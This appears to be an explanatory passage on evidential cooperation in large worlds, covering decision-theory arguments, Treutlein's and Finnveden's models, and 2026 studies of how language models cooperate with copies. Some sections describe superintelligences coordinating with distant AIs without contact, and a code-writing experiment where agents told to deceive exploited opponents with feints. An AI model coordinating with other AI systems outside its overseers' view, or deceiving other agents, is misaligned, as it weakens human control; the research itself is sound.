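Halving both correlations would halve the gains and losses without changing whether A should cooperate. Cooperation can therefore make sense even when both correlations are weak, as long as the correlation with agents of other values is strong enough relative to the correlation with A's own kind. In this example, it must be more than a third as strong. If each cooperator gave up 1 unit and provided 100, as in the example about suffering and art, it would only need to be more than a hundredth as strong.

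**Does the evidence cross the divide?**

Oesterheld expects decisions to correlate even between agents with different values, because how well an agent reasons is largely independent of what it wants. Finnveden gives a similar argument in *Implications of ECL*, using two groups of people who care about the far future, one that mainly wants to create good things and one that mainly wants to prevent suffering. The case for helping the other group is nearly the same for both, so someone in the first group who accepts it seems to have equal evidence that members of either group will accept it too.

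Finnveden also gives a counter-argument. People can already observe what others do, which gives them evidence about how often others accept such arguments. Their own decision may add little to this evidence, except about people who are especially like them, and that likeness may include having the same values.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) makes this the main reason for scepticism. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He applies the objection to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. If he is right, an agent could accept the theory behind ECL and still have no reason to change what it does.

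Jim Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he no longer stands by all of it. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. People can react differently to the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it, so even two slightly different versions of one person may not meet these conditions.

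Buhler compares this to evolution. When two animals look and behave alike, it is usually because they share a recent ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but this is much rarer. Likewise, agents who reason alike probably have similar origins, which would tend to give them similar values.

The link's fragility alone doesn't refute ECL. Buhler treats the link as all or nothing for simplicity, but many weak links can add up, and fragility may weaken A's correlation with both kinds of agent. The comparison with evolution is a stronger objection because it suggests that the correlation with agents who have other values would weaken more. How much more depends on which parts of an agent's reasoning affect this decision. Two agents might respond alike to the argument for cooperating even if they differ in almost every other way.

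Averaging over these uncertainties, Finnveden guesses that a person's decision provides at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. At exactly 10%, each unit given up in the illustration would have to provide more than 10 units, instead of 3, for cooperation to be worthwhile. The 10% figure is based on intuition, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a much lower number.

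**Humans, aliens and AIs**

Finnveden expects human choices to reveal less about distant AIs than about evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and the decisions they face are probably less like ours. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence's choice might reveal more about other superintelligences than about any evolved species.

ECL could be more relevant to superintelligences than to us. If better reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, superintelligences with different goals might make very similar decisions about whether to cooperate. But DiGiovanni's doubt that capable AIs would all reason alike applies here too. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents may fall into several clusters, with each agent's choice being evidence only about others in its own cluster. ECL could lead superintelligences to cooperate without any contact if clusters include agents with different values, but it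 would be of little use if agents in the same cluster mostly share the same values.

ECL might also affect how superintelligences treat rivals they can meet. Finnveden notes that committing to a demand too early is uncooperative because it risks leaving everyone worse off, so ECL might discourage it. This is a suggestion rather than a worked-out result, and it depends on the same correlations.

### Causal decision theory and the Evidentialist's Wager

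A CDT agent would reject ECL even if the correlations were perfect, for the same reason it would refuse acausal trade. Oesterheld sees a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation is true, because a commitment made today could affect all the branches that split off later.

Nguyen and Aldred point to several cases in which CDT seems to give bad advice. In one, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the proposition written on a slip of paper is that the past was such as to cause you to take the second of two bets.

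| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Second bet** | win $1 | lose $10 |

The first bet has the better payoff whether the proposition is true or false, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend it. But if the past causes all our choices, the proposition is false whenever someone takes the first bet, so they lose $1, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some defenders of CDT question whether this is a genuine decision problem.

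EDT has its own difficult cases, such as the smoking lesion problem, in which it seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. Its defenders reply that the lesion would affect the choice by making the agent want to smoke, so once the agent has noticed that desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruistic agent should usually follow EDT even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The paper's example adapts Newcomb's problem. You can take both boxes or only Box B. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in Box B if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

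Under CDT, taking both saves one more life, because the contents are already fixed. Under EDT, taking only B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8. If you think there is a 99% chance that CDT is correct and a 1% chance that EDT is, the weighted advantage is 0.99 lives for taking both and 0.088 for taking only B, so taking both is better.

If 1,025 distant agents face the same choice, and each is 1% more likely to take only B if you do, the stakes under EDT increase by a factor of 11.25. The case for taking only B then rises to 0.99 lives, and any more agents would make it the stronger case. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because you have no effect on what those agents do.

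The wager assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories by giving more weight to the one with more at stake. MacAskill and colleagues support this with the example of a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. When lives are at stake, a person who is unsure would seem reckless not to buy it. Yet under either theory, buying the book is worse than acting at once, because the person would be paying $5 to do what that theory already recommends.

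But an agent could also be unsure whether to hedge. It would then need a further theory for dealing with that uncertainty, another for doubts about that theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave open whether agents should hedge at all.

They also consider agents who tend to do the opposite of what A does. If these agents exactly balanced those who choose as A does, the evidence would cancel out, but that would be a striking coincidence. If the agents who do the opposite were in the majority, EDT would recommend the opposite act, and the stakes would still be high.

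The wager's main limitation for ECL is that it supports using the evidence without showing whether that evidence favors cooperation. In the illustration, if A's correlation with agents of other values is only 0.1, A should not cooperate under either EDT or CDT, so hedging between the two theories doesn't change what A should do.

Nguyen and Aldred would be uncomfortable if someone nearly certain of CDT accepted ECL only because the stakes were so high, which would resemble Pascal's wager. They don't think anyone should be that certain, given that philosophers still disagree. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured only one.

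**If the universe is infinite**

It is unclear how to compare the stakes in an infinite universe. Infinitely many agents save the same infinite number of lives whether each saves one or ten, so EDT seems to give them no reason to prefer saving ten.

One solution is to compare outcomes in larger and larger regions centred on the agent, and to count one outcome as better overall if it is better in every region beyond a certain size. MacAskill and colleagues show that the wager works under this rule. But the rule can conflict with the very plausible principle that if two outcomes contain the same people, and some are better off in one while none are worse off, that one is better. Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinite worlds cause trouble for every ethical theory that counts consequences. That is a fair defence, though ECL relies on a large universe more than most ideas do.

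### Who could take part, and what would count as cooperating?

A can help a distant agent only if that agent cares about what happens in A's region. An agent that wants to eat ice cream gains nothing if A makes some, but a paperclip maximiser that values paperclips everywhere could gain a great deal if A makes paperclips.

Finnveden calls an agent's values "universe-wide" if, given enough influence over distant regions, the agent would care more about that influence than about its effects nearby. Some people have such values, at least in part, but AIs might not have them by default. If only half the agents with other values in the illustration cared about distant regions, A's correlation with them would have to exceed about 0.33.

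The agents must also be able to gain from cooperating. They would gain nothing by swapping if each unit of resources used for another's goal produced only one unit of benefit. Diminishing returns make gains possible. For example, if A has already removed nearly all the suffering nearby, it could do far more for other values than for its own.

Real choices, however, aren't labelled "cooperate" and "defect", and agents in different situations might not even agree on what doing nothing would mean. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that these agents could all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. One agent's commitment could then be evidence that others commit too, even if they then act very differently.

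Nguyen and Aldred mention an unpublished argument that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. They guess instead that these differences reduce ECL's value without eliminating it. The agents must also choose the same weights for combining their values, without negotiating. Oesterheld proposes weights that give each agent an equal gain from the compromise.

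### Knowing what distant agents want

Oesterheld acknowledges that ECL seems to offer no guidance on which side to take on questions such as abortion or mass surveillance, because nobody knows what distant agents think about them. He argues that weaker evidence is available, since evolution probably favours some values over others and human history provides examples of how values change as cultures develop. Someone following ECL would then give more weight to values likely to be common across the universe than to peculiarly human ones.

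Finnveden guesses that aliens probably prefer more space to less and would rather deal with cooperative agents than aggressive ones. He also illustrates how to combine a value's popularity with your correlation with the agents who hold it. Suppose 10 times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but your correlation with them is half as strong on average. ECL would then make reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to creating that future.

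Buhler objects that A needs to know the values of the agents whose decisions are linked to its own. Even if A knew what agents interested in ECL wanted in general, the few linked to A might have very different values. Finding out their values could require simulations so detailed that they would use more resources than A could hope to gain. If A guessed instead, it might give up resources for agents who would never do anything for it.

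This objection is strongest against detailed plans. A policy of avoiding destructive conflict could benefit agents with many different values, so A wouldn't need to know their exact values. But that policy is useful only if A's choice is evidence about what enough of those agents choose, so appealing to common values can't avoid the problem of correlation.

Even sympathetic writers doubt that humans could do this well. Carlsmith thinks one can "control" what a copy does, but strongly suspects that any attempt to influence the whole multiverse with our present understanding would look misguided in hindsight. A's choice might also be evidence of strange distant consequences that A can't imagine, some of them bad. Nguyen and Aldred reply that this is true whether or not A takes ECL into account.

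Superintelligences would probably know much more about which values are common. One commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post observes that learning about one's partners seems to help acausal trade but hurt ECL, and suspects this is because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. Learning what distant agents value would help A to benefit them, but if A learned what they had chosen, its own choice would no longer give it evidence about theirs. A superintelligence might find it hard to learn a civilisation's values without also learning its choices, since a simulation detailed enough to reveal those values could also reveal whether the civilisation cooperates.

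## How much evidential cooperation could be worth

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might work in principle and still be worth very little. In 2018 Treutlein built a game-theoretic model of what its value depends on, and revised it in 2023. Treutlein assumes that the choices of enough distant agents are linked, and examines how much those agents could gain by compromising.

### What an agent can expect from the others

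The model has n agents, each in its own region of the universe. An agent's type covers its values and what it can do. Each agent knows its own type but can only guess at the types of others. An agent's utility is the sum of what every agent produces for its values, so the model leaves out agents that care about, for example, average happiness across the universe.

If all agents of the same type act alike, an agent of type t has an expected utility of

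u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t)

Here u(t′→t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′. The Σ sums over all types, including t. In words, an agent gets what it produces for itself plus what it expects from each of the other agents.

Whether compromise is worthwhile can depend on the number of agents. Suppose there are two equally likely types of agent. Each agent can produce either 2 points for each type, or 3 points for its own type and none for the other, and all agents will make the same choice. With one other agent, compromising gives an agent's type 2 + 2 = 4 points, while refusing gives it 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 on average. With ten others, compromising gives it 22 points, while refusing gives it 18 on average.

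When n is very large, an agent can ignore what it produces for itself. To see whether type t gains from a compromise, subtract its expected utility without the compromise from its expected utility with it, and divide by n − 1. Type t gains if

Σ p(t′ | t) × (extra utility t′ produces for t) > p(t | t) × (utility t stops producing for itself)

where the sum now covers only the other types. What the other types add, weighted by how likely they are, must exceed what agents of type t give up, weighted by how likely they are. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the left-hand side with the compromise and the default swapped, but a later proof has the signs right.) An agent that is certain everyone shares its values therefore can't gain from any compromise.

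### The double decrease

Treutlein works through a case with two equally common types of agent. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending x units on a goal produces √x points. Each agent assigns probability p to any other agent having the other type's values. For both types, p can be less than 1/2, because an agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

If every agent gives a share x of its resources to the other type's goal, an agent expects (1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x points from each of the others, compared with 1 − p without a compromise. The expected score is highest when x = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), where it reaches √(p² + (1 − p)²). At p = 1/4, each agent gives away a tenth of its resources and expects 0.791 points instead of 0.75, a gain of 5.4%.

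The table compares this with logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same number of points. In that case the best share to give is p.

| Value of p | Share given, square root | Gain, square root | Share given, logarithmic | Gain, logarithmic, 100 units each | Gain, logarithmic, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
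| **1/4** | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| **1/10** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, a lower p reduces the gain both because every agent gives away less and because an agent is less likely to benefit from what any other agent gives away. When p is small, the gain is roughly p²/2, so halving p cuts it to about a quarter. Stuart Armstrong, who noticed this effect in acausal trade, called it a "double decrease".

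Gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns because even a small gift greatly raises the other goal's score. If an agent with a billion units gives away 10% of them, its own goal's score falls by only 0.5%, while the other goal reaches 89% of its maximum score. With square-root returns, the same gift would lower the agent's own score by 5% and give the other goal 32% of its maximum. Treutlein connects the logarithmic case to what the technologist Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", where reaching a compromise matters far more than getting a larger share of it. The exact percentages depend on assuming that a goal with one unit of resources scores 0.

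A type can gain from cooperation even if it is rare. Suppose returns grow with the square root of what each agent spends on a goal, and everyone agrees that three-quarters of agents hold one set of values and a quarter hold another. In Treutlein's solution, every agent spends about 85% of its resources on the majority's goal and 15% on the minority's, whatever its own values are. The majority gains 23% and the minority 55%. In the table, the gains shrink because each type thinks its own values are the more common ones.

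Treutlein also shows that doubting whether agents of another type reason similarly has the same effect as thinking that they are rarer. This lets us quantify DiGiovanni's objection that agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values. Suppose both types are equally common, but agents with the other values are only a tenth as likely to reason similarly enough. The effective value of p is then 1/11. The gain is about 0.5% with square-root returns, and 8% with logarithmic returns and a billion units, so the objection is much more damaging in the first case.

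### When the two sides are unequal

The examples so far give both types the same abilities. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden asks when agents in very different positions could cooperate. Suppose A can pay $1 to give B $5, and B can send A any amount of money. Each thinks that keeping to a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. If the deal is for B to send $2.33 in return, A expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 ≈ $0.17 by keeping to it, and B expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33 = $0.17.

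A and B do different things here, so it is less obvious why one's choice should be evidence about the other's. Finnveden suggests that both could be deciding whether to follow the same general procedure of looking for a joint plan that would benefit everyone and then doing their own part. But agents might work out different plans, especially if they have to guess each other's beliefs.

In a large universe, each side also has to consider other agents who share its values. Finnveden imagines many paperclip maximisers that can each make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, and many staple maximisers that need the same resources to make either item. If an agent cooperates, each agent on its own side is 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and each agent on the other side is 10 points more likely to.

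Suppose the two sides are equally numerous, and each staple maximiser makes k paperclips in return for six staples.

- The paperclip maximisers gain if 0.1 × k is more than 0.2 × 1, so k must be above 2.
- The staple maximisers gain if 0.1 × 6 is more than 0.2 × k, so k must be below 3.

Any k between 2 and 3 therefore benefits both sides. If there were only one agent of each kind, A would gain only if k were above 10, and B only if k were below 0.6, so they couldn't make a deal. Cooperation is easier in the large universe because many agents with the same values will make the sacrifice or not regardless of what any one of them does, so an agent that refuses no longer saves its side the full amount.

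More generally, a deal is possible if

(c<sub>AB</sub> × c<sub>BA</sub>) ÷ (c<sub>AA</sub> × c<sub>BB</sub>) × (benefit ratio for A × benefit ratio for B) > 1

Here c<sub>AB</sub> is how much an A-type agent's cooperation raises the probability that a B-type agent cooperates, and the other c's are defined the same way. Each benefit ratio is how much one side gains for every unit the other gives up. In the example, the result is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The number of agents on each side cancels out because the smaller side can give more per agent.

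The evidence can also be stronger in one direction. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's cooperation makes each staple maximiser 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, but a staple maximiser's cooperation makes each paperclip maximiser only 5 percentage points more likely to. The result is still 1.5, but k must now be between 1 and 1.5. The side whose choices are weaker evidence about the other gives up less. If its choices were no evidence about the other side, it would have no reason to give up anything, and no deal would be possible.

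These calculations assume that everyone knows all the numbers. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could still work under some uncertainty, but acknowledges that finding a fair deal would be harder.

### Dependency equilibria

Nash equilibrium is a poor fit for ECL because it treats each player's choice as independent of the others'. In Treutlein's model, an agent in a Nash equilibrium pursues only its own values in its own region.

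*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) offers an alternative in which players calculate the expected utility of each action using the probabilities of the others' choices given that action. A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions, so that no player takes an action if another would have a higher expected utility.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 99% and both defect with probability 1%. A player who cooperates then expects 1 point, and a player who defects expects 0. The example includes a small chance of defection because a player can't work out what an action would be evidence of if its probability is zero. Spohn's definition lets that chance shrink towards zero, which makes mutual cooperation a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, since every Nash equilibrium is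 a dependency equilibrium.

Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to agents who are unsure of each other's types, and proves that any compromise is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium would. In the proof, each agent believes that the others will compromise if it does and will go back to pursuing their own values if it doesn't, so it has no reason to deviate.

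This shows that a consistent set of beliefs could support cooperation, but not that agents would have good reason to hold them. Treutlein also proves that if the agents' choices are independent, only the Nash equilibria remain.

The theorem doesn't help agents choose between compromises either, because it allows every compromise that benefits all types. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a similar problem for games in general. A typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, but its dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set.

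Spohn had the idea but put it aside for years because it seemed to make little sense. If A's choice depends on B's and B's on A's, there appears to be a causal loop. Spohn's answer is that both choices could have a common cause. Agents in distant regions may not share a common cause in the usual sense, but Treutlein suggests that their choices could be linked logically, because the agents apply similar decision procedures to similar problems.

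### Who might leave the compromise

Agents could use the Nash bargaining solution to choose a compromise, but it measures gains relative to what happens if bargaining fails, and in ECL nobody bargains. The obvious baseline is the outcome when each agent pursues its own values. Another is the threat point, where agents choose their fallbacks to get a better deal. Treutlein proves that a compromise based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium, even when it leaves some agents worse off than no compromise would. Threats seem less relevant when agents can't communicate them, but whether they matter in ECL remains an open question.

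Some agents might also prefer a compromise that leaves others out. Suppose each of A and B can produce 3 points for itself, 2.5 points each for A and B, or 2 points each for A, B and C. C can produce 3 points for itself, or 0.5 points each for A and B.

| | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No compromise** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Nash solution for all three** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| **A and B compromise without C** | 5 | 5 | 3 |

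The Nash solution gives C the most, although C does nothing for the others. A and B would do better without C, so the compromise isn't coalitionally stable, meaning a group could leave it and make all its members better off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem here.

Sometimes no stable compromise leaves everyone at least as well off as when all agents pursue their own values. Suppose A and B each produce 5 points for themselves and, as a side effect, 5 points for C. C produces another 5 for itself, for a total of 15. If A and B switch to a goal they share, they get 8 points each and C is left with 5. No compromise can give A and B 8 points each and still give C 15.

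Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists in this kind of model if each group expects outsiders to make whichever efficient deals are worst for it, but not to carry out threats. He therefore suggests measuring each agent's gains from what it would get if the others made such deals without it. In the last example, C would start from 5 points instead of 15, which makes a stable compromise possible. But the Nash solution might still be unstable. In the table's example, each agent would still start from 3 points, and A and B would still do better by leaving.

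Finnveden describes a similar game in which A and B can cooperate to gain $2 each, but C then loses $2. C can give up another $1 to give A and B $1 more each. If C does this, the three gain only $3 in total, so A and B can't each get at least $2 without leaving C worse off than if nobody had cooperated. C might still help if it took its own help as evidence that A and B would compensate it, so that it lost only $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden is unsure whether C could reasonably believe this.

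## What present language models do when they face copies and similar agents

Evidential cooperation has value only if AIs would choose to cooperate. Nobody can test how a superintelligence would choose, but researchers can ask today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which decision theory they favour. They can also have the models play games against copies of themselves or similar models.

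### Which theory models favour

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Some questions test understanding and have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend. Another 130 test attitudes, for example by asking what the agent should do, and are scored by whether the answer agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. Models that did better on the understanding questions tended to give more answers that agreed with EDT.

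This could mean that all models lean equally towards EDT and the weaker ones just make more mistakes. To check, the researchers looked at groups of questions about the same scenario and allowed for how well each model understood it. Models with better overall understanding still sided with EDT more often.

The pattern holds for newer models, but its strength varies by company. In 2026 the benchmark's creators found a correlation of 0.97 between understanding and rejecting CDT among Anthropic's models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Among OpenAI's models it was 0.55, or 0.44 with a broader measure of ability. The correlation with release date is also 0.97 for Anthropic's flagship models, so anything that changed steadily between releases could be responsible, including their training text.

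The same pattern appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic also found that its models favored EDT more often when they did more computation before answering.

These models may favour FDT rather than EDT. DTBench does not label FDT's answers, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of its questions. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for their preferred theory.

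But a preference for FDT doesn't explain every departure from EDT. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, departed at least partly from EDT on 17 of the clearer attitude questions, and on 13 of those, FDT and EDT imply the same answer.

### Games with a stated similarity

A model might endorse one theory in discussion and follow another when it has to choose. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the ones used earlier with one point added to each, so each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

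The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They then gave it a similarity score between 0% and 100%, defined as how alike the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and told it that the other agent could see the score too. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. When the prompt did state a similarity, the models behaved very differently from each other.

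| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defect at 0%; reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defects at every level |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both moves at every level and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

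The models' written reasoning helps explain these results. Many took a similarity of 60% to mean a 60% chance that the other player would make the same move. Most often they assumed it would otherwise defect, which makes cooperation worthwhile above 50% similarity. A few assumed it would otherwise make the opposite move, which raises the threshold to the 3/4 derived earlier from EDT. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 made this second assumption and calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4.

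At 100%, the same model argued that both players would defect because each would notice that defection is better whatever the other does. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same argument. Both models accepted that the players would make the same choice, but they used this to predict mutual defection. A superrational player would use it as a reason to cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection.

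Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the models' reasoning. Self-interest was important for all the models, while concern for the players' combined score was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers. So the cooperation doesn't seem to come from kindness, at least if the written reasoning reflects how the models decide.

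### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues generalise the models' most common line of reasoning into a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose all the players in a symmetric game plan to use the same strategy, and one of them considers switching. In a Nash equilibrium, that player expects the others to stick to the plan. In a similarity equilibrium, it expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stick to the plan. In either case, the plan is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching.

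In the prisoner's dilemma above:

- If both players plan to cooperate, each expects 2 points. A player who considers defecting expects 1 point if the other switches too and 3 if it doesn't, or 3 − 2b on average. Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least 1/2.
- If both plan to defect, each expects 1 point. A player who considers cooperating expects 2 points if the other switches too and none if it doesn't, or 2b on average. Defection is therefore stable if b is at most 1/2.

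Above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. Similarity equilibria give a more definite prediction than dependency equilibria, which permit both outcomes, because they fix in advance how strongly the players' choices are linked.

When b is 0, the definition matches that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose whatever is best for all of them if they all do the same thing. For values in between, Kundu and colleagues prove that each of n players falls short of that best outcome by at most 1 − b<sup>n−1</sup> times the gap between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. When b is 0.9, the limit is 10% of the gap for two players but 65% for eleven.

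Some games have no similarity equilibrium unless b is 0 or 1. One is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 point for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both players plan to play rock, a player who switches to paper gets 2 − b points on average, which is more than the 1 point from a tie. Players also gain by switching if both plan to play paper or both plan to play scissors, and Kundu and colleagues show that playing at random isn't stable either.

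Kundu and colleagues offer this as a description of how language models behave and leave open whether a rational agent should choose this way. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would reject it as a rule for choosing, since b might measure only a correlation.

The predicted similarity threshold for cooperation has had some success in describing how models behave. When Kundu and colleagues made each player's cooperation worth 3 more points to the other, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly always once similarity reached a point between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 leaves the predicted threshold unchanged, and it made little difference to the models' choices. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation at around 50% similarity.

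The theory's predictions are less accurate with three players. In one of the games, each player can put one unit into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. The threshold is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed at all. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Gemma stopped cooperating when the prompt described the players as 20% different instead of 80% similar, and resumed only when the difference was 0%.

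In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight when the stated similarity was 0%. Its reasoning was that a completely different opponent would do the opposite and swerve. But the opponent receives the same figure, so two copies of Gemma would crash.

### When the score means nothing

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it measures something relevant to the decision. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that their score came from sources such as tests of moral judgement, scientific knowledge or personality, or from random die rolls or coin tosses. The supposed source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated when those scores reached 100%, one in about 25% of cases and the other in 67%. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but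 said it was unavailable.

People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. For AIs the weakness could be dangerous, because a rival could easily invent a high score, which these models would treat as true, and then defect.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had the models play each other. One score measured how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. They often disagreed, so the scores were low and nearly all the models defected, averaging 1.02 points. The researchers then showed each model the other's answers and explanations and asked it to judge how similar they were. The models judged themselves to be much more similar than their answers suggested, and with these scores the average rose to 1.62 points.

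Rivals would probably have to work out for themselves how similar they are. Kundu and colleagues mention work by Meulemans and others (2026) in which models get no similarity score and must infer how similar they are from a record of past interactions. Agents with no causal contact wouldn't have even that record. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two are the same model. If this holds more widely, systems from different makers could cooperate as readily as copies, provided they had good reason to expect each other to reach the same conclusion.

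These experiments mostly used small or inexpensive models at a low reasoning setting, and each condition had only ten answers. The prompt also introduced the similarity as a "twist", which might have encouraged models to look for a clever answer.

### How training can teach defection

Further training can change a model's attitudes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the results of training Kimi K2.6 this way in games against its own copies.

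In one of the 32 scenarios, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. According to the prompt, the other vendor is the same model reading the same instructions. The payoffs are those of the original prisoner's dilemma. The researchers collected 16 answers at a time and scored each by the average points it would earn against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers scoring above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

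Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect, and each faces the other 15. Cooperators average −0.07 points and defectors average 1.07. Defectors score above the group's average of 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. With these payoffs and 16 answers, a defector always scores 1.13 points more than a cooperator in the same group. If all 16 cooperate, each gets 1 point, but none scores above the average, so the rule does not reinforce their cooperation.

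The rule favours defection because it evaluates each answer as if the other 15 were fixed, which is also how a CDT agent evaluates its options. But all 16 answers come from the same model, so training that makes one more likely to defect makes the others more likely to defect too. The rule doesn't count the points lost this way. A rule that compared whole groups would favour cooperation, because groups with more cooperators have higher averages.

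Kimi learned to defect in the games, and its general views on decision theory also changed. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked an open question. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 moved the other way. None of its training had involved philosophical discussion of this kind.

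The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. The researchers designed it to produce the effect as easily as possible, and they think it very unlikely that companies would train models on games this close to the prisoner's dilemma. In more varied settings, the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker, and other training might cancel it out. Anthropic's models have moved away from CDT over successive releases, so if their training includes any such pressure, something else has outweighed it.

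### Models that write programs for each other to read

Researchers can have models write programs that read each other's code, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, instead of telling the models how similar they are.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every other name in the code was scrambled too, so it was following the program's logic and not just recognising a famous strategy. But programs like FairBot rely on certainty, and even with only the strategies' names hidden, o4-mini was wrong about roughly one in eight of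 these short programs.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of play, then saw each other's code and rewrote their own, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it would help. They tested the agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

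The instructions affected the programs. Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints. The cooperative agents focused on defending themselves and were the most likely to copy their opponent's approach. The deceptive agents didn't score substantially more than their opponents.

This is mild evidence that readable code supports cooperation. However, both sides used the same model, so neither was much better at hiding or spotting a trick. The agents also met repeatedly, which gives even ordinary players a reason to behave well. A superintelligence facing a weaker rival in a single high-stakes encounter would have neither restraint.

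### Reasoning or imitation?

Language models learn from human writing, including decades of argument about Newcomb's problem and cooperation between copies. A model might cooperate with its copy because it has followed the argument for doing so, or because people who write about such cases often recommend it.

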